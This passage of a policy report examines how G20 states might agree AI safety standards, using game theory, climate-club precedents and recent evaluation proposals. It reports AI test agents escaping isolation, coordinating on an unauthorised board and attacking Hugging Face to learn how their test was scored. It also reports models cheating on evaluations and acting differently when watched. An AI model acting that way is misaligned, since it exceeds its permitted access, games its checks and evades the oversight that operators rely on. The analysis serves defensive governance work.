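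A government also has reasons to do some safety work whatever other countries do. Britain, for example, wants to know whether a new model could help someone attack its ministries, even if no other country tests for this. An agreement adds little to such work except shared methods. It can add the most where a country's safety work mainly protects foreigners.

### A worked example with two states

The numbers in this example are arbitrary and only show the logic. Two states, A and B, each choose strict or lax testing for their developers. Strict testing lowers a state's payoff by 2. If only one state is lax, it gains 4 and the strict state loses 4, perhaps because the lax state's developers release better models sooner. Each lax state also lowers each state's payoff by 3, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do.

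| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A: −2, B: −2 | A: −9, B: 1 |
| **A is lax** | A: 1, B: −9 | A: −6, B: −6 |

If B is strict, A gets −2 by being strict and 1 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets −9 by being strict and −6 by being lax. Being lax is better by 3 either way. B faces the same choice, so both are lax and get −6, although each would get −2 if both were strict. A declaration in favour of strict testing would not change any number in the table.

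That difference of 3 is the temptation to be lax. A lax state saves 2 by not testing and is better off by 4 in the competition, but suffers 3 from its own carelessness. It ignores the other 3 it inflicts on its rival.

A penalty above 3 on every lax state therefore makes strictness the best choice whatever the other state does. With a penalty of 4, A would get −3 by being lax against a strict B, compared with −2 by being strict. Against a lax B, it would get −10 by being lax and −9 by being strict. A doesn't need to trust B or guess what B will do. If both states believe the penalty will be imposed, both will be strict and neither will incur it.

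But somebody must be able to impose the penalty, and the G20 can't fine anyone. It is more realistic to suppose that strict states penalise lax ones through their own laws, and that lax states penalise nobody. A's best choice then depends on B's. If B is strict, A does better by being strict (−2) than lax (−3). If B is lax, nobody penalises A, so A does better by being lax (−6) than strict (−9). "Both strict" and "both lax" are now stable, because neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, and many call this sort of game a trust dilemma.

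Which outcome the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. A gains 1 from being strict if B is strict and loses 3 if B is lax, so A should be strict only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to be strict. A penalty of 6 would lower that threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 12 would lower it to 25%. The more confident the states are in each other, the smaller the penalty they need. A summit can therefore help even if it creates no penalties, because leaders who publicly commit to the same start date give each other a reason to expect strictness.

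With more states, a critical number of members plays the same role. Suppose the temptation is still 3 and each strict state can penalise a lax one by 0.25. A lax state facing twelve strict ones breaks even by joining them, and a thirteenth makes joining worthwhile. If one strict state has a big enough market to impose a penalty of 1.5, it needs only seven smaller partners. The same agreement can therefore fail with eleven members and succeed with fourteen, because members do better by leaving when membership is below the critical number and outsiders do better by joining when it is above.

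### Is an AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Researchers disagree about whether states that race to build advanced AI are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would race even if it fully trusted its rival not to, so stopping it takes a penalty. In a trust dilemma, reassurance that the rival will hold back might be enough.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, takes the first view. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the same result by assuming that states value their capability relative to a rival's. A state that slows down alone then loses security immediately, while the danger from badly controlled AI comes later. Both states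 therefore cut safety to the lowest level they can manage with, which is below what would be best for the world.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, replied that the race is so dangerous, even for the winner, that it is better modelled as a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrated a similar view with numbers. If neither side races, each gets a payoff of 5, but a side that races alone gets only 3, because it may well lose control of what it builds.

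The disagreement is mostly about how much a careless state endangers itself. In the worked example, if each lax state caused damage of 7 instead of 3, being strict would be a state's best choice even without a penalty. A payoff table shows only what follows from an assumed level of danger, so it can't settle this disagreement.

### How high must the danger be?

Two groups of researchers went further in 2026 and calculated when states would choose restraint over racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically relevant work. Racing makes a state more likely to win but gives the winner a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. The researchers expressed the harm from that catastrophe as a multiple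 of the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

Their formulas predict that two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest will both race if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6. If the harm is above about 8.9, each prefers to pause even if the other races. In between, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, as in the example where only strict states punish. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so an agreement that shares the benefits of AI with whoever comes second partly substitutes for a penalty. A state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause than the leader, because it has little hope of winning unless it hurries.

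These thresholds depend on debatable inputs. The researchers based the 15% risk on surveys of experts, who disagreed widely. If the risk is 5%, the same formulas imply that both states race until the cost of catastrophe reaches about 2.9. The work is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the existence of a middle range, in which expectations decide whether states race, doesn't depend on the exact inputs.

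Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar middle range in a very different model. In it, two companies developing AI can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. When the better of the two companies' AI systems gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

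Whether companies race or slow down together depends on the effective rate of disaster from racing and three other quantities. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible AI development, *α* the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the effective disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies can't sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing is unstable and matching the pace of safety research is stable. Between the two cutoffs, both are stable. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and safety research at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

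Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because a company that waits for it gives up less growth. This gives governments a strategic reason to fund such research, besides its direct use. Even a small loss can deter a company from slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, a leader keeps racing when its rival does, although slowing down would reduce its earnings by less than 2%.

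### What should rivals know about each other?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that openness between rivals could increase the danger. In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and an upper limit, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is also its probability of avoiding a disaster.

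The researchers varied how much the teams mind losing to each other, which they called enmity, and how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Maximum enmity, capability matters more | Half the enmity, capability matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
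| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that can see a rival just behind it has a strong reason to skimp on safety for a small edge. But more information isn't always worse, because in the second column full openness is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Adding teams usually raises the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the table becomes 60%.

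Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later pointed out that the most capable competitor doesn't always win a technology race. When they added luck to the model, openness about capabilities was the most dangerous condition only when a lead in capability almost guaranteed victory. If luck mattered more, it was better for competitors to reveal what they could do. They also warned against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

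Fudenberg and Koh found a further advantage of openness. In the middle range of risk, the companies in their model can slow down together because each threatens to resume racing if the other cheats. This threat is weak if a company can work in secret, because it can build a large lead before its rival notices. Provided the risk never gets too high, the joint slowdown collapses if cheating takes longer than a certain time to discover.

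The results differ largely because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once, while the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching and responding to each other. Governments that have signed an agreement are more like those companies, so they need to learn of breaches quickly. *Racing to the Precipice* still gives them reason to be careful about what they publish. An inspector could confirm that a developer completed its tests without telling competitors exactly how far behind they are.

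### Climate clubs and the critical number

Most economic research on how to get states to pay for a shared benefit concerns climate change. The basic difficulty is free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit while others pay. A country that considers only its own interests counts only the damage its emissions do at home. Nordhaus (2015) calculates in *Climate Clubs* that if there were ten such countries of equal size, each would set its carbon price at a tenth of the efficient level. A government that weighs an AI accident only by the harm to its own citizens likewise leaves out any harm abroad.

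A treaty could remedy this by making members take each other's losses into account, but only if they find it in their own interest to keep it, because no court can force a sovereign state to stay. As more countries join, each has to do more under the treaty, and the temptation to leave grows. In Nordhaus's simplest model, only coalitions of two or three countries are stable. Nordhaus reports that the economist Scott Barrett reviewed existing treaties and found very few for global public goods that got countries to do much more than they would have done anyway. Those that succeeded included penalties in areas other than the one the treaty addressed.

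A state that carries out a threat to resume racing also endangers itself. For climate policy, Nordhaus proposed a penalty from a separate area, trade. Members of a climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. With a carbon price of $25 a ton and a tariff of 2%, he estimated that the United States would lose about $10 billion a year by staying out while everyone else was in. The members would gain from the tariff, so they would have little reason to drop it.

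The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, offers some evidence. *Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, attributes the treaty's success partly to a threat to restrict trade with countries outside it. The article also cites Barrett for the idea that a prisoner's dilemma can become a coordination problem if each nation prefers to do its part once most others have committed to theirs.

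Most frontier AI developers are in two countries, so a coalition of those two could cover most of the danger, though it would be far too small to address climate change. For the same reason, a coalition of seventeen members might achieve little without the countries that host the leading developers. Nordhaus also favoured a carbon price because it gives negotiators a single number to discuss. AI safety has no equivalent, and a government that dislikes one test can always argue for another. This is a reason to start with a few requirements that are easy to compare, such as a deadline for reporting incidents.

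### What members could offer or withhold

The most direct penalty would be to limit market access. A group of states could allow the sale of a frontier model only if its developer had met the agreed standard. Unlike a tariff, this would hurt the states that impose it, because their own businesses would lose a useful product. Critics could also object that it creates an unnecessary obstacle to commerce, which G20 ministers said in September that standards should avoid. It would not directly affect a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratories.

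Public procurement is an easier place to start. A government can decide on its own to buy only from developers that meet the standard, and departments such as health and defence have large budgets. But this gives companies that don't want public contracts no incentive to comply.

Members could also share test results and accept each other's tests. Developers would then be tested once instead of separately in every country, which would lower the cost of strict testing. In the worked example, lowering that cost from 2 to 1 would reduce the temptation to be lax from 3 to 2. Outsiders would miss this benefit but lose nothing they have today, so they would have less reason to retaliate. Members should still pass urgent warnings to everyone, because an outsider unaware of a dangerous flaw endangers members too.

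Access to advanced models and chips is probably the strongest incentive. A country without a frontier developer might accept strict rules in return for early use of a model that helps defend its hospitals and banks. Chips are harder to use as an incentive, because the American ban on selling them to Chinese companies gives China no reason to be strict if the ban stays in force whatever China does. Washington would have to lift the ban when China complied.

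Public embarrassment is relatively easy to impose, and it can hurt a country if investors react, as they may when the Financial Action Task Force, the global body against money laundering, puts a country on its "grey list".

Rewards, like penalties, can make strictness a state's best choice. In the worked example, a payment above 3 to every strict state would be enough. But somebody would have to pay every state that complied, while a believable penalty rarely has to be used. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, a modelling study, found that the best policy begins with rewards while few cooperate and switches to penalties once enough do. It adds that penalties are very hard to put into practice in international agreements. For AI, this order would mean offering shared tests and access to models early, and restricting markets only after most large economies had joined.

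These benefits should depend on what a state does, not on whether it has signed. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* says countries need incentives to join with serious commitments, to remain and to comply. A tariff on non-members helps with the first two but gives a member no reason to keep its promises. The agreement can also make cheating less rewarding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges possible AI agreements by how much the first state to break one would improve its chance of winning the race. An agreement is more stable when that improvement is smaller.

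The G20 is unlikely to impose a penalty itself, because the targeted member could block the text. It could instead agree on what counts as strict testing, which is largely a coordination problem. Members could then use their own laws to make market access or procurement conditional on meeting that definition. Without a common definition, each country would penalise something different, and a developer could not meet all the demands.

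### Companies, and governments that doubt the danger

Most of these models treat a state as a single player that decides how careful its developers will be. But companies build the AI models, lobby against rules and may move work abroad. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled the companies and found that, above a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. A government could therefore sincerely choose strict standards and its companies could still race. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models how developers respond to a minimum level of safety, and its title suggests that a badly designed rule may make things worse. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party may also prefer a quick success before the next election to what is best for the country over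 decades.

A single figure for expected damage also hides how likely and how large the loss is. An expected damage of 3 could mean a 30% chance of losing 10 or a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 3,000. A government could recover from the first loss but might not recover from the second. Nobody has reliable data for either probability, because the accident in question has never happened.

Governments also disagree about the danger, and leaving this out may be the most serious gap in the simple models. Suppose state A puts the damage from each lax state at 3, while state B thinks the danger is imaginary and puts it at 0. B's temptation to be lax is then 6, because it expects to save 2 in testing costs and gain 4 in the competition. A penalty of 4 would deter A but not B. B might also conclude that A had invented the danger to hold it back, and a heavier penalty could confirm its suspicion.

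Evidence can therefore partly substitute for a penalty. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that including cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control in a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. That helps only if governments believe the risks are real. A doubtful government is more likely to believe a result that its own scientists have reproduced than one that Britain reports to it, so Britain has good reason to share its test methods with doubtful governments before they agree to anything.

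## What could the standards require?

Between July and October 2026, four groups published proposals that could supply much of the text of a safety standard: AISI, OpenAI, the evaluation network (an international group of government testing bodies) and three American agencies. All the proposals are voluntary, but they address different people and apply at different stages of a model's life cycle.

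The network's proposal is the most detailed and the narrowest. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test a model somebody else built, on existing tests that a computer grades automatically, often with the help of another AI model. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of AI agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser, and of propensity, which is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way rather than whether it can. Most of Burnham's concerns are about the areas left out. The network will pay particular attention to agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

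OpenAI aimed higher in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, the day before Burnham spoke at the United Nations. It wants the United States to lead other countries in agreeing how to measure capabilities, assess risks and judge whether safeguards are adequate, including for AI that does AI research. Each government would then decide whether to put the standards into its own law. OpenAI ruled out licences, approval of models and compulsory checks before release, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reported. This would suit a company that sells its models in many countries, because it would face one set of tests and need no new permission to release them. But OpenAI doesn't oppose all compulsory rules. In *The AI policy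 window is open. We need to act*, published twelve days earlier, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States.

The other two proposals came in October. The AI Security Institute wrote that rapid progress had outpaced several of the ways developers manage risk, and set out the technical practices and controls it considered most urgent. Four days later, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published ten practices for handling incidents while training or testing what they call "super intelligence" agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

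| Proposal | Who should act | At what stage | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES, July | Outside evaluators | Once there is a model to test | Advice |
| OpenAI, September | Frontier developers, governments and technical bodies | Mainly development, plus incidents at any stage | Standards that each government may adopt or ignore |
| AI Security Institute, 12 October | Frontier developers | Mainly development | Best practice that could later inform formal standards |
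| American agencies, 16 October | Organisations that train or test AI agents | Before, during and after a training run or test | Voluntary practices |

### What happened at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 helps in judging what these proposals would achieve. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

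The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

Many developers already promise to test their models for dangerous abilities. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All the policies in METR's original study used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop a biological weapon or to automate AI research. A shared standard would have to make results comparable across companies. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the British and American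 institutes test models differently.

The network's advice shows how much an evaluator has to specify before two results can be compared. The evaluator first defines exactly what the test should measure, then adjusts the instructions and settings to bring out what the model can do. This second step, called elicitation, matters because a model that misreads its instructions can look weaker than it is. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting until the score goes up may only have found settings that suit those questions.

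NAAIMES recommends dividing the questions into three groups. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to explore, 150 to tune the settings and the remaining 46 for the result it reports. It should not look at those 46 until the settings are final. It should also keep full logs, record the model's version and whether its safeguards were on, and state how uncertain the result is. An outsider with access to the records could check nearly all of this, so these requirements could go into a standard now.

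Agreeing on what counts as success is harder. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and about 71 hours under a third scoring method.

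Suppose a standard required extra security for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under one scoring rule and well over the limit under the other two. Each rule is defensible, because a model that finds the answer file has not shown that it can do the task, but has shown that it can get around the rules, which is also dangerous. A developer would prefer a rule that exempted its model, so governments need to settle the scoring before anyone knows which models will exceed the limit. They could also require evaluators to publish the result under each rule.

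Even that would not make the number reliable. METR had warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three figures are far above that. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, so a standard would have to fix that limit or require results at several limits.

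A requirement to test capabilities would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a capability test. More tests run the same way would have created more chances for something to go wrong. It would have been more useful to know beforehand what the agents tended to do when a shortcut was outside their task.

AISI measured something close to this in September. It put models in a simulation and counted how often they carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the target relies on) without being asked to. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported. A developer with such a result would have good reason to tighten its controls before giving the model access to real systems.

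But a low rate would be weaker evidence of safety than a high rate is of danger. A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. NAAIMES points out that a model may suspect this without saying so, and that measuring such unspoken awareness is still a research problem. A standard could reasonably require developers to run propensity tests and report the results, but setting a pass mark would be premature.

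### Securing models and test environments

Developers usually test dangerous agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off set of computers where an agent can act without affecting anything outside. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the American agencies ask operators to give agents access only to what a task needs, and to route any outside connection through a monitored gateway that permits only listed addresses. They also ask for particular attention to any channel through which someone could copy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

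OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for itself. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November 2026, concluded that the responsible approach for now was to train frontier models with no live internet access. The paper described cutting the entire computing cluster off from the internet and having teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out.

A total ban on internet access would be awkward for people who test hacking ability. AISI gave its agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment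 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This happened at the body offering to help the world write standards, which suggests that competence and good intentions are not enough. A sensible standard might ban internet access by default and allow exceptions only when someone watches the run live and can stop it.

Security requirements are the type most likely to have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since an agent without internet access cannot break into another company. But if a standard had only required OpenAI to isolate its agents, the company might have sincerely answered that it already did. A better standard would require a separate team to try, before each high-risk run, to reach the internet and the other agents from inside the sandbox, and to record its attempts. Those tests might have exposed the path to the outside or the channel that the agents used for their 70,000 messages.

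These requirements are close to ready, because they draw on long experience in ordinary computer security. The new difficulty is that the potential intruder is the model itself, which starts inside the system and may be very good at finding mistakes. The American agencies advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. A sandbox that held one model may not hold a more capable one, so developers would have to repeat the test for each new model.

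### Being able to step in

Burnham's first guardrail is that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. An OpenAI rule makes part of this precise. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the company halts the process that set it off, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the times in the alert log with the times of the halts.

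However, the 30 minutes start with an alert, and OpenAI's main trouble in July was noticing the attack, which lasted three days. Another week passed before the company traced it to its own agents. A response deadline doesn't help if no alert comes, or if so many come that staff learn to dismiss them.

A standard should therefore also test detection. The American agencies suggest placing canaries in test environments. These are decoys that an agent has no legitimate reason to touch, so contact with one reveals an escape. An inspector could trip a canary without warning and measure how long a person takes to notice and stop the run. Like a fire drill, this test requires no theory of AI. If OpenAI had been able to pass such a drill, it would probably have ended the attack on the first day.

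The agencies also advise operators to have shutdown policies for cases where monitoring fails or someone tampers with it, and to check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting. Operators should preserve the model and its environment for investigators. The Hugging Face case suggests that standards should also require operators to give someone on duty the authority to halt an entire run without first asking the people whose deadline depends on it. About 700 agents took part in that case, so stopping a single process would have achieved little.

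It is much less clear how good the monitoring has to be. Monitors for advanced models often read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, so a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. OpenAI says it is still developing better ways to measure this difference. In July, AISI published early lessons and open problems from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors. A standard can require a monitor and a response time today, but a claim that the monitor catches 99% of dangerous actions would mean little without agreement on which actions to test it with.

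OpenAI's proposal for AI research done by AI systems raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI wants rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom. A trigger could be the share of changes to a new model that no person has examined. But developers would count changes differently, and changes could count as examined even if a tired engineer approved 300 of them in an afternoon without checking them properly. OpenAI also proposes common measures of progress towards self-improvement, which would have to be in place before the oversight rules.

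### Reporting incidents

The American agencies have done the most to define what a developer should report. They define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. So if a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat the result primarily as a control incident.

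By this definition, the attack on Hugging Face was clearly an incident, because OpenAI had asked its agents to hack but not to hack that company. The unauthorised message board would probably have been reportable earlier, at least as a near miss. The near-miss category is valuable because, if OpenAI had found and reported the board when the messages began, it would have had to explain how isolated agents were talking to each other, perhaps before any of them attacked anyone.

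The word "significant" is still open to interpretation. OpenAI's proposal includes common severity levels and reporting thresholds, which would make it more precise. A simple scale might distinguish events that stayed inside the sandbox, events that reached outside systems, and events that harmed people. Governments could agree on a scale like this fairly quickly, since it is mostly a coordination problem.

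The agencies set no fixed deadline for telling the government about a control incident, and ask operators to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. A standard would need a deadline in hours and a rule for when the count starts. If a 24-hour limit ran from the start of the attack, OpenAI would have breached it on 12 July, before it suspected anything. If it ran from discovery, OpenAI would have had until 21 July, but a developer that monitored its agents badly would get more time to report. Counting from discovery is fairer, provided that a separate rule requires companies to look for incidents.

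Reports from victims could also help. Hugging Face knew about the attack by 16 July. If it had told an office in touch with every frontier developer, the office could have asked each one to check its recent tests. That might have shortened the four days before OpenAI identified its agents, although the report would have come too late to prevent the attack.

The amount of detail should depend on the time available. An early notice could be a few lines on what happened, whether it is still going on and who may be affected. A full account takes longer. OpenAI and METR published theirs on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI made the connection, which is reasonable for a study of 1,200 agents' behaviour but far too long for a warning. Some of the detail should stay confidential. Canada's AI safety institute makes a useful distinction for test results in ISED's *What information should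 AI evaluators share?*. According to AISI's summary, evaluators should state their purpose and method openly but withhold material that could help someone cause harm, such as data on biological weapons or ways round a model's safeguards.

Governments and companies both seem to want progress on incident reporting. After reports that more of its agents had misbehaved on the public internet, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo. On 12 October, Narayan announced changes to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* pointed out that how well the changes work will depend on which organisations they cover and what counts as "frontier". A G20 definition would be most useful if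 it were agreed before member governments each wrote their own.

### Making a written case before a risky step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the idea comes from safety-critical industries. Like Burnham's first guardrail, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer.

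In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. By November, the company was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release.

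Requiring the case this early fills a gap. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They also report that laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice do require developers to plan for the risks of internal use. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with the Californian and European rules in mind, but the framework's processes apply to models the company has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

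Before the July test, a safety case might have claimed that the agents could not reach outside systems, that they could not communicate with each other, and that staff would quickly notice if they did either. All three claims would have been false. Writing them down would have helped only if someone had then asked for evidence of each, which would most likely have led somebody to test the barrier between agents. A company in a hurry could also have produced a long, confidently worded document without testing anything. The value of a safety case therefore depends heavily on who reads it and whether that person has the power to reject it.

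The easiest kind of safety case is also becoming unavailable for the leading models. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks. OpenAI can hardly argue this for Astra, since it said in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that the model might meet its own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The developer then has to argue that the model won't use the ability, or that the developer can contain it if it tries, and both claims are much harder to support.

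OpenAI's latest proposal has the same problem. The company wants developers to agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would be of how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help decide when the model has reached a limit. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but two models could predict text equally well and differ greatly in how well they hack. The company hasn't specified the exact limit or what a developer would have to do to pass it, and most of the scientific difficulty is in those two choices.

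### Are the methods good enough to standardise?

Most of the requirements that are ready concern what a company does, such as keeping logs, testing its sandbox, answering alerts within a set time, holding drills, reporting incidents on a common form and writing down its reasons before a risky step. An inspector can check each of these without settling any deep scientific question. The requirements that need more research concern what a model is like, for instance whether it will behave well when nobody is watching. A first international standard could include the requirements that are ready and, for the others, require developers to publish their evidence.

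Some critics may think even this is too early. A standard written too soon can force companies to keep using a poor method after better ones appear, and can give the public more confidence in the method than it deserves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* called the science of measuring AI safety relatively immature in 2024, and that science has not obviously matured as fast as the models since. If the G20 had made the network's July document compulsory on the day it appeared, inspectors would have spent the summer checking automated question-and-answer tests, and the document would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July.

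Companies also learn to pass whatever test is compulsory. A model trained on the test questions, or on similar ones, can score well without having the ability or good behaviour the test was meant to detect. This can happen with voluntary tests too, but a legal penalty gives companies a stronger incentive to train for the test.

One reply is to give each test method an expiry date. A test might lapse after twelve months unless a technical body renewed it, so an outdated test would drop off the approved list if nobody acted. The general duty to test would remain. NAAIMES already recommends numbering each version of an evaluation so that people can trace each result to the exact test that produced it, which would make changes to the list easier to follow. However, frequent renewal requires expert staff, and a developer with good lobbyists could try every year to get an inconvenient test dropped.

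Drafters can also use the outcome-based wording that G20 ministers favoured in September. A rule such as "No agent can reach an outside system without authorisation" should stay useful longer than a list of approved firewall settings, and an inspector can test it by trying to reach an outside system without authorisation. But such wording helps little with Burnham's first guardrail, because nobody yet knows how to check whether it has been met.

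Waiting has drawbacks too. Developers already decide every week whether a sandbox is secure enough or an alert can be ignored. Without a standard, they use private methods that may be no better than a flawed first standard and that outsiders cannot criticise. For drills, logs and incident reports, a slightly wrong first version does little harm and is easy to correct. A flawed pass mark for a model's trustworthiness could do more harm, because a developer could cite a meaningless pass as permission to take a step it cannot undo.

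## Have such forums made standards stick before?

Such forums have made standards stick in finance and tax, though unevenly. Small groups of rich or large economies have written rules on bank capital, money laundering and corporate tax. Much of the world then put these rules into national law, although none of the groups could order a country to do so. The rules spread fastest where ignoring them cost a country money. Large economies, especially the United States, still delayed or avoided the parts they disliked.

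### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is the obvious precedent for Britain, because G20 leaders created it at a London summit in April 2009. They re-established the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller body that the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors had founded in 1999, and gave it a broader mandate. The FSB received a charter in September 2009 and worked for almost four years before it gained a legal identity, as a non-profit association under Swiss law, in January 2013 (FSB, 2018).

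The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) lists as members authorities from 24 countries and territories and the European Union, mostly finance ministries, central banks and market regulators. They commit to implement international financial standards, take part in monitoring and undergo peer reviews, in which officials from other members assess their progress. They decide by consensus, and the charter is not intended to create legal rights or obligations.

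The main difference from a G20 working group is the staff. The secretary general serves for five years and the chair for three, so both outlast any G20 presidency. Staff owe their duty to the board alone, and the charter requires enough of them to have open-ended contracts to preserve institutional memory. A new G20 president therefore inherits work already under way. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, houses the secretariat in Basel and helps to fund it.

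CLMR's *Financial Stability Board Handbook for Peer Reviews* describes two kinds of peer review. A thematic review compares all the members on one standard, and a country review examines one member. Members face no penalty for a bad review. The FSB has reviewed even the United States, praising its progress in monitoring risks to the whole financial system but noting how fragmented its supervision was, according to CLMR's *FSB publishes peer review of the United States*.

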